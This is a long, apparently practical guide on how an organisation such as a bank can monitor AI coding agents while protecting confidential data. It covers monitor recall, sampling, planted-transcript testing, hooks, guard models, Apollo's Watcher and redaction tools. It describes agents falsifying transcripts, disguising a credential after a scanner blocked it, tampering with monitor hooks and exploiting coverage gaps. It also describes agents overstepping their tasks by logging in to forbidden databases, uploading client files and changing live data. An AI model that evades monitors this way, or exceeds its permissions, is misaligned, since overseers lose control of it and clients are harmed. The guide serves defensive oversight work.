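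Transcripts are sometimes incomplete or false. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes what METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because of container resets and runs that ended early. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used tricks that made the recorded commands and outputs differ from what happened. A monitor that reads only the transcript can't fix this, so the bank should also keep the database's own login records, which the agent should not be able to edit.

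### A sample of the traffic

If the bank monitors a random 20% of sessions with the 90% monitor, it will catch 0.9 of the five harmful ones on average. The assumed 60% monitor would catch three on average if it read every session. Sampling is therefore a poor way to protect confidentiality, because the bank would catch fewer harmful sessions and still send 2,000 transcripts a week to another company. It does save reviewers time, because false alarms fall to about 20.

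Companies that sample usually do so selectively. At the time of its Mythos Preview report, Anthropic's monitor of prompts and responses covered 25% of the exchanges in which an agent took an action through the most commonly used agent software, and 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use.

Sampling exchanges loses less than sampling sessions, because later prompts usually repeat what happened before. If the software picks each exchange independently and every prompt includes the full history, the monitor has a 25% chance of seeing the forbidden login when it is the last action of a session, and about a 96% chance when ten more actions follow. An agent that does something harmful and then stops is the hardest to catch under this scheme.

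Anthropic compares its coverage gaps to a fixed reduction in recall. This comparison is reasonable if harmful acts occur at similar rates inside and outside the gaps, but it would be wrong if an agent learned where the gaps were. Anthropic says a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of them, though it thinks its models are unlikely to exploit them. It did not measure how many incidents it missed because of the gaps. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic has since extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of agents.

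A high overall percentage of monitored traffic can hide an important omission. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI reported leaving less than 0.1% of traffic unmonitored, yet its monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper that applies criminology to AI incidents, notes that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the runs behind two reported cases. At the bank, sessions involving unapproved agents and personal accounts are the most likely to go unmonitored, because the bank's logging would not capture them.

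### What providers and deployers each know

A monitor with no restrictions would need both the provider's information and the deployer's, and neither side has all of it. A provider may have the agent's full reasoning while its customers get a summary or nothing. METR could use some of OpenAI's reasoning traces only because OpenAI gave it access. The provider can also measure signals inside the model while it runs. A probe is a small classifier trained on those signals, and *Telling FIBS* concludes that probes effectively detect sabotage, including deception that the agent never states. A bank that uses the model through an API can't measure those signals or see whether the same attacker is using stolen accounts at three other companies.

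The bank knows who the engineer is, which ticket the work belongs to and whether a manager has approved a repair to live data that night. Without those facts, a provider's monitor might flag an authorised login or let an unauthorised one pass. The bank also knows that its security team attacks its own login page every Thursday. Those attacks may look like misuse to anyone else.

A provider could send its alerts to the customer and let the customer add what it knows, as Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards do in different ways. The bank can also give its monitor a short statement of the engineer's permissions with each transcript. Neither step gives the customer's reviewers the model's internal signals, and no one seems to have published a measurement of how much recall the two steps together recover.

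### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

A deployer choosing a monitor may find few published results from providers to rely on. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines what AI companies report about monitoring the agents they use for their own work. Offline monitoring means reviewing actions after they have happened. As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything on the subject.

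Anthropic and OpenAI both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts made to contain the kind of harm a misaligned AI might do. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but GovAI criticises it for not reporting how often they pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. If employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, this is weak evidence that the monitor catches subtle cases. GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge the overall effectiveness of either system.

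GovAI wants companies to publish the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. It also recommends that synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks a company fears, because otherwise the review and escalation rates mean little.

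Anthropic's Mythos Preview report includes one small test of the later stages. Staff inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and the filters forwarded four. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The filters discard 95% of the alerts they receive, and Anthropic regularly changes them without checking the effect on recall. If the bank's filter performed the same way, it would cut false alarms from 100 to five and reduce the expected number of sessions caught from 4.5 to 3.6. That trade-off might be worthwhile, but five test cases are too few to show it.

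### Testing the whole pipeline with planted transcripts

The bank can't practically measure recall by reading the sessions its monitor passed as harmless. A monitor with 90% recall would miss one harmful session every two weeks, so a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 transcripts to find it. At ten minutes each, that would take more than 3,300 hours. The bank can measure recall in far less time by planting transcripts whose harmful content it already knows.

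Someone outside the review team could start with ordinary coding sessions and add the acts the bank fears. In one session, the agent uses a password to change a live record. In another, text on a web page leads it to upload a file. Some acts should be blatant, while others should involve only a single command that is easy to miss. Every name, balance and password should be invented.

Each harmful transcript also needs a harmless partner. If every planted login to a live database is forbidden, a monitor can score perfectly by flagging all such logins. The partner might contain the same login after a manager has approved it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) balances each part of its benchmark in a similar way, with 50 cases that contain a decision the monitor should disclose and 50 that don't. The researchers report detection and false alarms together because a monitor can reduce false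 alarms by missing more.

Fifty harmless cases are enough to identify a crude monitor but not to estimate the bank's workload. A monitor that flags none of them could still have a false-positive rate of 6%, or 600 false alarms a week. The bank should measure this rate on a week of real traffic, where nearly every flag will be false because only five of the 10,000 sessions are expected to be harmful.

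The planted transcripts should enter at the same point as real ones, spread over several weeks, and reviewers should not know which ones are planted. One person keeps a list of them and steps in before anyone suspends an engineer's account over an invented incident. The results might look like this.

| Stage | Planted transcripts left, out of 50 (assumed) | Likely reason for a loss |
|---|---|---|
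| The monitor receives the transcript | 48 | Logging does not cover some tool or subagent |
| The monitor flags it | 43 | The model misjudges the act or refuses to answer |
| The filter keeps the alert | 36 | A rule against false alarms is too broad |
| A reviewer opens the alert within a day | 34 | The queue is too long |
| The reviewer escalates it | 27 | The reviewer misjudges it, or the alert leaves out the evidence |

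In this invented result, the monitor flagged 90% of what it received, but the bank acted on only 54% of the planted incidents. With 50 planted incidents, the true figure could plausibly be between 40% and 68%. A better model would not recover the nine transcripts lost between the filter and the reviewer. The last row matters if the bank hides file contents from its reviewers, because they may dismiss a real incident they can't see clearly. The bank should also record how long each escalation took.

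Some organisations shorten the review queue by setting aside activity with a known explanation. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review in which a model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing. Staff read the 62 and a random sample of 30 from the testing group. The bank could treat its security team's Thursday exercises the same way, and the random check would make it harder for an insider to pass off misuse as part of an exercise.

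The same planted set can show how much a confidentiality restriction reduces detection. The bank runs each transcript through the full monitor and the restricted one and counts how many each catches. If the surrounding code is invented or already public, the bank can send the set to an external monitor without disclosing anything confidential. It should set both thresholds to give the same false-positive rate on a shared collection of harmless sessions. The almost 18,000 public coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues released could serve as that collection, though a bank's work will look different. If the external monitor catches 45 of the 50 and the local one catches 30, the bank can replace its guessed recall figures with measured ones of 90% and 60%. To fill the gap in the research on hidden files, it could run the local monitor again with the file contents blanked out.

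Using published tests can save the bank from writing some of its own. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's test datasets from this work, along with code for scoring monitors, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. These datasets don't include the bank's systems or rules, so they can help compare models but can't replace tests based on the bank's own work.

A good average is also weak evidence of how the monitor will perform against an opponent who has studied it. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring. The monitor that reasoned before giving its verdict largely withstood about three-quarters of the medium-effort strategies, but it caught almost none of the attacks that used the best one. The bank should have a skilled tester try to beat its monitor, and report the worst result separately from the average. It should repeat the planted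 tests whenever it changes the agent, the monitor or a filter, because any of these changes can lower recall without producing an error message.

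## Running the monitor on your own machines

A local monitor's model runs on the deployer's own devices or servers, so transcripts do not have to leave them. A complete set-up has three layers. Hooks record what the agent tries to do and can stop it, fixed rules settle the clear cases, and a model judges the cases the rules cannot settle. Hooks and rules run on ordinary computers and cost little. The model needs a graphics processor (GPU) and regular upkeep, and some products marketed as self-hosted run it on another company's servers.

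### Hooks

A hook is a moment, such as just before a shell command or just after a file edit, when the agent software runs another program and passes it a description of the event. For some events, the agent waits for the program's response, which can allow the action, refuse it or make the agent ask the engineer.

*13 million tool calls* describes how the security team at Elastic, a search and security software company, wrote a script of about 280 lines that records every tool call in Cursor. In the two months after a rollout in May, the script logged more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines. It approves every action before writing to the log, so a fault in the script loses a line of the log but doesn't hold up an engineer. If the script crashes, Cursor goes ahead anyway, unless the company has set the hook that runs it to block on failure.

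In the log, agents read files about four times as often as they ran shell commands. They also connected to more than 300 MCP servers, and 86% of those servers had only one or two users each. At the bank, each of those servers might be missing from the inventory.

Elastic records command lines, file paths and tool names, but not file contents, prompts or replies. This makes the log less sensitive than a transcript, though a command line can contain a password. The script also saves the raw description that Cursor supplies with each event, so a bank that copies the script should check what those descriptions contain. The log is also weaker evidence than a transcript, because it would show the bank's agent logging in to the live database but not the instruction that forbade it.

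Hooks miss any session in which they are not running, and this can go unnoticed. Elastic's deployment tools reported success on machines that were collecting nothing, because Cursor reads its hook settings only when it starts and nobody had restarted it. Watcher, a coding-agent monitor from the AI safety company Apollo Research, has similar gaps. If an engineer works inside a development container, a sealed-off environment with its own files, Watcher neither reviews nor records the session unless someone has set it up inside the container, and "Nothing warns you," according to Apollo Research's *Dev containers*. Codex submits only the calls for which it would ask permission, so its other calls run before Watcher can check them, according to Apollo Research's *Blocking and trailing review*. The bank should regularly compare the machines that have an agent installed with those that send events.

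### Fixed rules

A rule compares an action with a pattern, then allows the action, refuses it or passes it on. For example, one rule might refuse any command that sends a key file to an outside address, and another might approve any command that only lists files. Rules work instantly and always give the same result for the same action. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* reports that rules settled 55% of actions in Apollo's own traffic.

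Rules can also detect types of data. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes a tool that uses a local detector to find personal data in what an agent receives and sends, then checks each use against the agent's privacy policy. Language models turn the written policy into formal rules once, and the checks then run without them. The tool blocked US social security numbers that agents running on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek did not refuse to process through third-party tools. Harrow Shipping's overdrawn balance may be harder to detect because, unlike a social security number, it has no fixed format.

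Hand-written rules do badly on actions their writers did not foresee. In *AgentTrust* (June 2026), such rules judged only 48% of unfamiliar agent actions correctly, while a strong general model judged about 84% to 85% correctly and blocked almost no harmless ones. Whether a command is appropriate can also depend on the session. Apollo gives the example of installing a package, which may be what the task needs or may download malicious code.

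An agent can also build a command from variables, so the text a rule checks differs from what runs. Watcher sends such commands to a model instead of letting a rule approve them. The OpenAI agent that disguised a credential after a scanner blocked it got past a fixed check in much the same way.

At the bank, a rule against connecting to the live database would stop the forbidden login if the agent typed the database's address into a command. It would fail if the agent wrote a short program to make the connection, because the command itself would only run the program. Blocking the connection on the network would work in both cases and doesn't require a monitor.

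### Open models small enough to self-host

For the judging layer, a deployer can download a guard model, a model trained to assess another model's inputs or outputs. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes guard models as the mainstream open-source tool for content moderation. The original Llama Guard, from 2023, and Qwen3Guard both assess prompts and responses, and Llama Guard sorts them into a fixed list of harms.

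More recent models let the deployer write the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that reason about whether a piece of text breaks a written policy and report the answer, so the bank could change its policy without retraining them. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, from August 2026, describes a much smaller model that answers one yes-or-no question about a text or image and returns a score, so the bank could set its own threshold.

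A few guard models are designed for agents. *AgentDoG* (2026) judges a whole session, and *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) also identifies the source of the risk. *ToolSafe* (2026) introduces TS-Guard, which checks each tool call before it runs. The paper compares TS-Guard with AGrail, an agent that works through a checklist for every action. AGrail took about eight times as long per check and performed substantially worse.

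| Model | Size | Hardware | What it judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | 7 billion parameters | About 14 GB of GPU memory | Prompts and responses, against a fixed list of harms |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (2025) | 21 billion, of which 3.6 billion are active | A GPU with 16 GB | Messages and chats, against a written policy |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b (2025) | 117 billion, of which 5.1 billion are active | One H100, a data-centre GPU | Messages and chats, against a written policy |
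| AgentDoG (January 2026) | 4, 7 or 8 billion | About 8 to 16 GB | Whole agent sessions |
| Shieldstral (August 2026) | 3 billion | A GPU with 16 GB | Text and images, against a yes-or-no question |

The hardware entries for OpenAI's models come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* and *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*. Those for Llama Guard and AgentDoG are estimates that assume two bytes per parameter, and long transcripts need more memory. "Active" parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. Their number affects the model's speed, but the whole model has to fit in memory.

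The published accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well a model would monitor agents, because none of the tests contained a tool call. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it applied all of them correctly. The larger model got 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 52.2% for an internal OpenAI tool. On ToxicChat, a set of messages that people sent to a chatbot, both open models scored slightly below GPT-5. So a model that fits on a single modest GPU can roughly match a large hosted one at moderating chat.

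Judging actions is a different task. *AgentTrust* (May 2026), which has the same short title as the June paper, points out that Llama Guard's verdict on a disk-erasing command depends on the surrounding text, not on whether the command is irreversible. *AgentDoG* tested older guard models on one exchange at a time and counted a session as unsafe if the guard flagged any exchange. At the bank, a guard used this way would see the database login without the instruction that forbade it.

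Large hosted models do poorly on this task too. In *OSGuard* (2026), models had to sort the actions of agents that operate a computer into allowed, unrelated to the task, and unsafe. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.62 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect, while the most balanced guard in the test averaged about 0.8. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) points out that guards look for harmful actions, so they can pass a session in which the agent skipped a required step. If the bank requires a backup before any change to a client record, its monitor's policy has to include that requirement.

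A monitor also reads text that attackers may have written. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user tried to trick the model into saying "access granted", a phrase that a system message had prohibited. The smaller safeguard model resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the general model it was built from. The test used ordinary chat, which the safeguard models aren't designed for, so it may not predict how they behave when classifying text. The bank could test this by planting transcripts in which a web page includes a message to the monitor saying that everything is fine.

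### Local collection with remote judging

A product can run its hooks on the engineer's laptop and its database on the deployer's server, but still send every transcript to a hosted model. The buyer therefore has to ask where the product collects transcripts, where it stores them, and where the model that judges them runs.

Watcher comes in two versions. In the Apollo-hosted version, storage and judging run on Apollo's cloud, according to Apollo Research's *Watcher*. In the self-hosted version, engineers' machines send transcripts to a server that the customer runs. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* advertises that Watcher "can be fully self-hosted", and an earlier Apollo Research announcement promised that with a local backend, sensitive logs "never leave your control".

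With the default settings, a self-hosted Watcher server stores data on the customer's machines but doesn't judge it there. According to Apollo's security page for Watcher, the server sends prompts, agent output and tool results to models run by OpenAI and Anthropic. The customer uses its own accounts with those companies, so its own contracts apply, and the server sends no usage data to Apollo. Apollo Research's set-up guide, *Watcher Self-Host*, lists model providers' keys among the things the customer must supply. If a product described as local requires such a key, its judging model probably runs elsewhere.

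The default set-up would add OpenAI to the bank's inventory. Anthropic already receives most of this text because it runs the agent's model. If rules settled 55% of the bank's assumed 456,000 weekly tool calls, as they did in Apollo's traffic, about 205,000 calls a week would go to the first hosted model, each with an excerpt of the session. Almost every session would send something. The recipients can also change between versions, so the bank should check them after each upgrade. The security page lists OpenAI and Anthropic, while Apollo's technical overview lists Anthropic and Google as required.

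Self-hosting also makes the bank responsible for deletion. Watcher keeps session content indefinitely unless an administrator sets a limit of 7 to 365 days. Even then, it keeps the judging model's written explanations. If one of them mentions Harrow Shipping's balance, the balance stays in the database after the transcript is deleted.

### What Watcher's figures cover

When an agent running Claude Code proposes an action, Watcher checks the rules first. If the rules don't decide the case, a cheap, fast model scores the action and can approve it but not refuse it. A stronger model then scores any action not yet approved, from 1 for ordinary work to 10 for a catastrophe. By default, a score of 6 or more stops the action or sends it to the engineer. Reading a password file unnecessarily scores a 5, so the agent may continue, while sending credentials outside the company scores a 9.

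Apollo reports that this arrangement catches 93% of severe failures, flags fewer than 1% of harmless tool calls, and increases the agent's running cost by 3% to 5% and its running time by 6% to 8%. A cheaper version catches 88% of severe failures and increases the cost by 1% to 3%.

These are the maker's own figures. Apollo measured detection on 1,965 tool calls from 900 sessions, made by inserting failures into real coding work. "Severe" means a score of 8 to 10 and "harmless" a score of 1 to 3, so neither headline figure covers the doubtful cases in between. Strong AI models assigned the scores, after Apollo checked the method against more than 100 steps labelled by a researcher. Apollo also chose its models and thresholds based on their results on its own evaluations, which usually makes a product look somewhat better than it will on new data.

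Apollo also reports, perhaps more usefully for the bank, that Watcher blocks fewer than one action in 1,000 in daily use. At the bank, that would be at most about 456 blocked actions a week, or roughly one per engineer, which most engineers would probably tolerate.

None of this shows how well Watcher works with a self-hosted model. Apollo obtained the 93% with GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 4.7, which run on their makers' servers. Apollo offers to connect self-hosted models for enterprise customers but publishes no results for those models, and it warns on its security page that other models "may impede monitor performance". The bank also can't replace the live monitors with its own. According to Apollo Research's *Graders*, live blocking always uses monitors that Apollo manages, though customers can add instructions such as a ban on logging in to a particular database. A bank that wants everything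 in-house should ask Apollo to run its planted transcripts through both configurations before it signs.

### Weaker models, upkeep and a narrower view

A model that fits on the bank's own hardware will usually be weaker than the best hosted one, and the evidence conflicts on how much this matters. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models score 2,904 coding sessions with inserted failures. The smaller models did poorly, and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly failed to flag violations. The June *AgentTrust* paper found that a small model caught about as many dangerous actions as a large one but raised more false alarms. The tasks may explain the difference, since *AgentTrust* tested individual actions and Apollo's models graded whole sessions. Small models may be adequate for catching an obviously destructive command but not for judging a long session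 that slowly goes wrong.

Mid-sized models made mistakes too. In one session, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, which changed live data in ways that were hard to reverse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but gave it a 2, compared with a reference score of 8, partly because the pipeline had finished without errors.

The study also found that letting small models reason first made them substantially better, and that averaging two cheap models often beat one run of an expensive model, especially when the two came from different companies. All 16 models were hosted, so the bank would have to test whether the same is true of open ones.

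If the 456,000 calls fall within a 40-hour week, the bank's monitor has to check about three per second on average, and more at busy times. Rules might cut that to one or two. OpenAI warns that its safeguard models can be slow and need a lot of computing power, and it runs smaller classifiers before its own version. Reading each session once, at the end, is much easier because there are only about 250 sessions an hour. But someone also has to keep the hooks working as agents change, and replace the judging model when the agent becomes too capable for it to assess. Three engineers with other duties may not be able to keep up with this work for long.

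A local monitor can connect sessions within the bank but not across companies. It also doesn't protect against a company that intends harm, since that company controls the monitor. These limits are not a reason to go without a local monitor, because the provider still runs its own checks on the traffic it receives.

### A monitor that the agent can alter

If the monitor and the agent run under the same user account, the agent can usually do anything to the monitor that the engineer can. Apollo Research's *Hardening dev containers* says that in its standard container example, a process in the workspace can stop Watcher, edit the hooks or read Watcher's credentials. Docker warns that an agent with direct access to a project folder can change the settings folders for Claude Code and Codex. Prompt injection could get an agent to tamper with the monitor, and an overeager agent might do so because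 a hook was blocking its task.

The remedy is to move as much of the monitor as possible out of the agent's reach, though no step protects it completely. Administrators can own the hook files so that the engineer's account can't edit them. They can also set the agent to ignore all other hooks, but they then have to test that the setting still works in each new version of the agent. Watcher can run in a separate container with its own credentials, but anyone who controls the host machine can still look inside both containers. The company can also refuse every action while the monitor is down, but Apollo points out that a Watcher outage then interrupts development.

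A separate server is safer still, because an agent on a laptop can't edit files on it. The bank could send all model traffic through a proxy, a server between the engineers' machines and Anthropic, and record and check requests there. Anthropic recommends checking requests at a proxy as one of several layers, and having the proxy add credentials to outgoing requests so that the agent never sees them. If the bank handled its database password this way, the password wouldn't be in the settings file for the agent to misuse. The proxy would still miss an agent that connects to a provider by another route, so the bank should also block direct connections.

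Elastic's engineers can remove its hooks if they have administrator rights. The company relies partly on noticing when a machine stays active but its events stop. This is a sensible check for the bank too, although it only detects the removal after it has happened.

### Sending only uncertain cases outside

The bank can combine the two kinds of monitor by having a local model read everything and a stronger external model read only the cases that the local one flags as suspicious. OpenAI does something similar in areas such as biology, where small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content for a reasoning model to review. The number of transcripts that leave the bank depends heavily on whether the local model selects single actions or whole sessions.

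The bank could run Watcher's fast model on its own hardware and leave the stronger one outside. In Apollo's tests, the fast model passed about 6% of all actions to the stronger one. At that rate, it would send out about 27,000 of the bank's 456,000 weekly actions, each with an excerpt of its session because the stronger model needs the context. If these actions were spread at random, about 94% of sessions would have at least one sent out. They probably cluster in certain sessions, so the true share would be lower, but it could still be most sessions. The bank couldn't give these actions to its own engineers instead, because each engineer would get about 68 a week.

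Far less data leaves your machines if the local model scores each whole session after it ends. As before, the table assumes that the local monitor alone has 60% recall and flags 3% of harmless sessions, while the external one has 90% recall and flags 1%. When the local monitor acts as a filter, it uses a lower threshold. The table assumes it then passes 80% of harmful sessions and 10% of harmless ones to the external monitor, or 90% and 20% at an even lower threshold.

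| One week at the bank (assumed) | Transcripts sent to the external monitor | Harmful sessions caught, out of 5 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local monitor alone | 0 | 3 | About 300 |
| Local filter passes on 10% of harmless sessions | About 1,000 | 3.6 | 10 to 100 |
| Local filter passes on 20% of harmless sessions | About 2,000 | About 4 | 20 to 100 |
| External monitor alone | 10,000 | 4.5 | About 100 |

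With the 10% filter, the bank keeps nine in ten transcripts on its own machines, catches more than the local monitor would alone, and gives its reviewers much less to read. The external monitor catches 90% of the four harmful sessions it receives, or 3.6. If both monitors tend to miss the same difficult sessions, the figure would be closer to four. The number of false alarms is a range because it depends on whether both monitors wrongly flag the same harmless sessions.

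The 20% filter sends out as many transcripts as a random 20% sample would, but it catches more than four times as many harmful sessions because it selects which ones to send. The external monitor cannot catch a harmful session that the filter holds back, so the bank should set the filter's threshold for high recall and accept more false positives.

This arrangement reports the forbidden login only after it has happened. The bank still needs rules and a local model to check actions it can't undo, such as changes to live records, uploads and deletions, while the agent waits. If such actions are rare, the local model could refer them to the engineer.

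The local model picks the 1,000 transcripts it sends out because they involve passwords, live databases and client records, so they probably contain much more than a tenth of the bank's secrets. If the external monitor runs on Anthropic's models, the transcripts go to Anthropic, which has already received most of that text. If it runs anywhere else, a new company gets about 52,000 of the bank's most sensitive transcripts a year, unless the bank cleans them first.

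## Redacting or summarising before anything is sent

Redaction means removing or replacing the sensitive parts of a transcript before someone else reads it. If the bank sends its 1,000 most suspicious transcripts a week to an external monitor, it can redact them on its own machines first. The methods below range from removing a few words to sending only statistics. Each discloses less than the one before, but the evidence against an agent is often in the passwords, file names and client records the bank wants to hide.

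### Patterns for passwords and keys

The lightest method is a scanner that redacts text in a known format, such as a key with a standard prefix or a line that starts with `password =`. It leaves everything else unchanged, including Harrow Shipping's balance and the bank's code. This makes monitoring only slightly less effective, because it matters that the agent used a password but not what the password was.

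Scanners can miss keys that appear in unexpected places. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes an agent that listed the programs running on a computer. The list included the full command used to run one experiment, which contained a live key as a fallback value. A scanner that looks for a key standing alone after an equals sign can easily miss this one, leaving it in the conversation for every later request.

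### Models that find personal data

A model can also use the surrounding words to judge whether a number is a phone number or a part number. OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model for this job, in April 2026. It has 1.5 billion parameters, of which 50 million are active, so it runs on a laptop. It accepts up to 128,000 tokens at once.

Privacy Filter labels text rather than generating it. In a single pass, it estimates whether each token is ordinary text or belongs to one of eight categories: private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, private dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. To process a token, each of the model's eight layers can use the 128 tokens before it and the 128 after it. A second step then chooses the most plausible sequence of labels, so that the filter masks a whole phone number rather than fragments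 of it. Users can adjust this step to mask more or less.

OpenAI reports that the filter found 98% of the personal data in a large synthetic test set, and that 94% of what it masked was personal data. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter found 96.5% of credentials in program code, but a quarter of what it masked there was not credentials. The filter also depends heavily on clues. In short test sentences, it found 71% of secrets that came just after a label such as "password" and 36% of those without a label. The password in the bank's settings file probably has a label, but one printed in an error message may not.

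Independent tests have mostly found lower recall. Priyadarshini and Ghanem (*ASIRF*, 2026) compared the filter with their own method, and Uppala (*OpenAI Privacy Filter*, 2026) ran it on 32 benchmarks.

| Text | Who tested it | Share of sensitive text found |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic personal data | OpenAI | 98% |
| Credentials in code | de Bourcy and colleagues | 96.5% |
| Credentials in code | Priyadarshini and Ghanem | 86% |
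| Synthetic cybersecurity text | Priyadarshini and Ghanem | 53% |
| English financial text | Uppala | 49% |
| Synthetic financial text | Priyadarshini and Ghanem | 27% |

The scoring rules differ, and Priyadarshini and Ghanem wrote their own definitions of what counts as sensitive in finance, so the 27% partly reflects a disagreement about what to hide. Uppala's explanation matters more to a bank: the filter finds formatted account numbers but misses facts in running prose, such as an employer's name. The filter still beat Presidio, Microsoft's widely used open-source tool, on every set of personal data Uppala tried. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), which presents a rival tool for removing names from criminal case files, reports that Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of sampled cases.

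Privacy Filter has no category for company names or balances, so even if it worked perfectly, it could leave both Harrow Shipping's name and its overdraft in the transcript. To hide them, the bank would have to retrain the filter on its own labelled examples, which de Bourcy and colleagues say takes fairly little data. Priyadarshini and Ghanem's method avoids retraining by giving a small language model written definitions of what to hide. The best model they tried found 80% of the sensitive financial text, but about half of what it masked was harmless. One of their models took about five seconds per passage. If a tool call takes as long as a passage, the 46,000 calls in each week's 1,000 transcripts would need about 64 hours of computing.

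People don't agree on what to hide either. In *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), 85 participants hid 89% of the items that the researchers considered sensitive in any setting, but only 48% of those whose sensitivity depended on context. The bank therefore needs a written list of what counts as confidential before it can judge any tool.

Even a good filter will miss some secrets when it processes many transcripts. If each of the 1,000 transcripts contained one password and the filter found 96.5% of them, about 35 passwords a week would still leave the bank. If it found 86%, about 140 would. Keeping live passwords where the agent can't access them is safer than relying on a filter to find them.

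### Placeholders that keep track of who is who

If a tool replaces every sensitive item with the same word, a monitor can't tell one client from another or a test database from a live one. The tool can solve this by replacing each item with a consistent placeholder made of a type and a number, so that Harrow Shipping is always [CLIENT_1].

Xia and Park's tool, SlotGuard, redacts agent transcripts before they are sent. It turns the path `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` into `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`, which hides the people and the company but still shows that the file is a PDF in a legal folder. It replaces passwords with fake ones in the same format. A table on the user's machine matches each placeholder to its original, and the tool restores the real value only when the agent runs a command. Because SlotGuard sits between the agent and its model, the model's provider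 doesn't receive the values SlotGuard replaces. At the bank, it could remove the database password from requests to Anthropic.

SlotGuard derives its identifiers from a secret key that changes with each session, so an outsider can't match them directly across sessions. Changing the key also makes it harder for a monitor to notice an agent opening the same client's files every week for three months. The bank could keep the same key for longer, but the recipient could then build up a history of [CLIENT_1].

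### The bank's session, redacted twice

In another variant of the bank's session, the agent saves the crash record to a file and uploads it to a public file-sharing site, perhaps to make the error easier to inspect. The table shows the original and two redacted versions.

| Line | Original | Typed placeholders | Generic redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The engineer asks the agent to fix the fee program and not to touch the live customer database | [ENGINEER_1] asks the agent to fix [PROGRAM_1] and not to touch [LIVE_DATABASE_1] | [REDACTED] asks the agent to fix [REDACTED] and not to touch [REDACTED] |
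| 2 | The agent opens the fee program | The agent opens [PROGRAM_1] | The agent opens [REDACTED] |
| 3 | The agent opens a settings file and sees the database password | The agent opens a settings file and sees [PASSWORD_1] for [LIVE_DATABASE_1] | The agent opens [REDACTED] and sees [REDACTED] |
| 4 | An error message prints Harrow Shipping's record, and the agent saves it to a file | An error message prints [CLIENT_1]'s record, and the agent saves it as [CLIENT_FILE_1] | An error message prints [REDACTED], and the agent saves it as [REDACTED] |
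| 5 | The agent uploads the file to a public file-sharing site | The agent uploads [CLIENT_FILE_1] to [OUTSIDE_ADDRESS_1] | The agent uploads [REDACTED] to [REDACTED] |
| 6 | The agent fixes the code and reports success | The agent fixes [PROGRAM_1] and reports success | The agent fixes [REDACTED] and reports success |

Typed placeholders let a monitor see from line 5 that a client file went to an outside address. The bank can then look up the client on its own servers. With generic redaction, the same line could describe a test report going to the bank's own storage.

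The typed version works only if the bank's software labels everything correctly before it removes the originals. The software has to check the upload address against a list of the bank's own addresses and keep track of where the file came from, in this case a client record. The local detector that Zheng and colleagues built performs some of these steps. If the software mislabelled the file as [LOG_FILE_1], the external monitor would probably allow the upload.

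### Why code resists redaction

A password is a separate string that a tool can cut out, but the secret in a program may be its logic. Suppose the bank's fee program contains this invented line:

`if days_overdrawn > 3 and client.tier != "gold": fee = balance * 0.019`

Replacing the names gives this:

`if a > 3 and b.c != "d": e = f * 0.019`

A competitor who knew that the line came from an overdraft program could still work out most of the pricing rule. The monitor, however, would lose information it needs. The commands `live_db.update(client, balance)` and `test_db.update(client, balance)` would become `g.update(b, f)` and `h.update(b, f)`, so the monitor could not tell which database the engineer had put off limits.

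The bank could instead withhold the program files and send the commands, with the names of databases and recipients replaced by typed placeholders. The external monitor could still catch the upload and the forbidden login. It would miss a security hole that an agent wrote into the fee program, so a local monitor would have to check the code changes.

### Metadata only

The next step is to drop the text and record only details of each event, such as the time, tool, file size and recipient type. The upload might appear as "14:07, file upload, 2 KB, outside address". This is enough to notice an agent that suddenly sends out hundreds of files, or one that connects to a live database when agents never should. Like Elastic's log, this record leaves out what the engineer asked for.

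Metadata can be confidential too. The path in Xia and Park's example reveals a user, a company and apparently a planned layoff before anyone opens the document. The bank should replace file names and command lines with categories, such as "client file", before it sends a metadata log outside.

### Identifying a client from what remains

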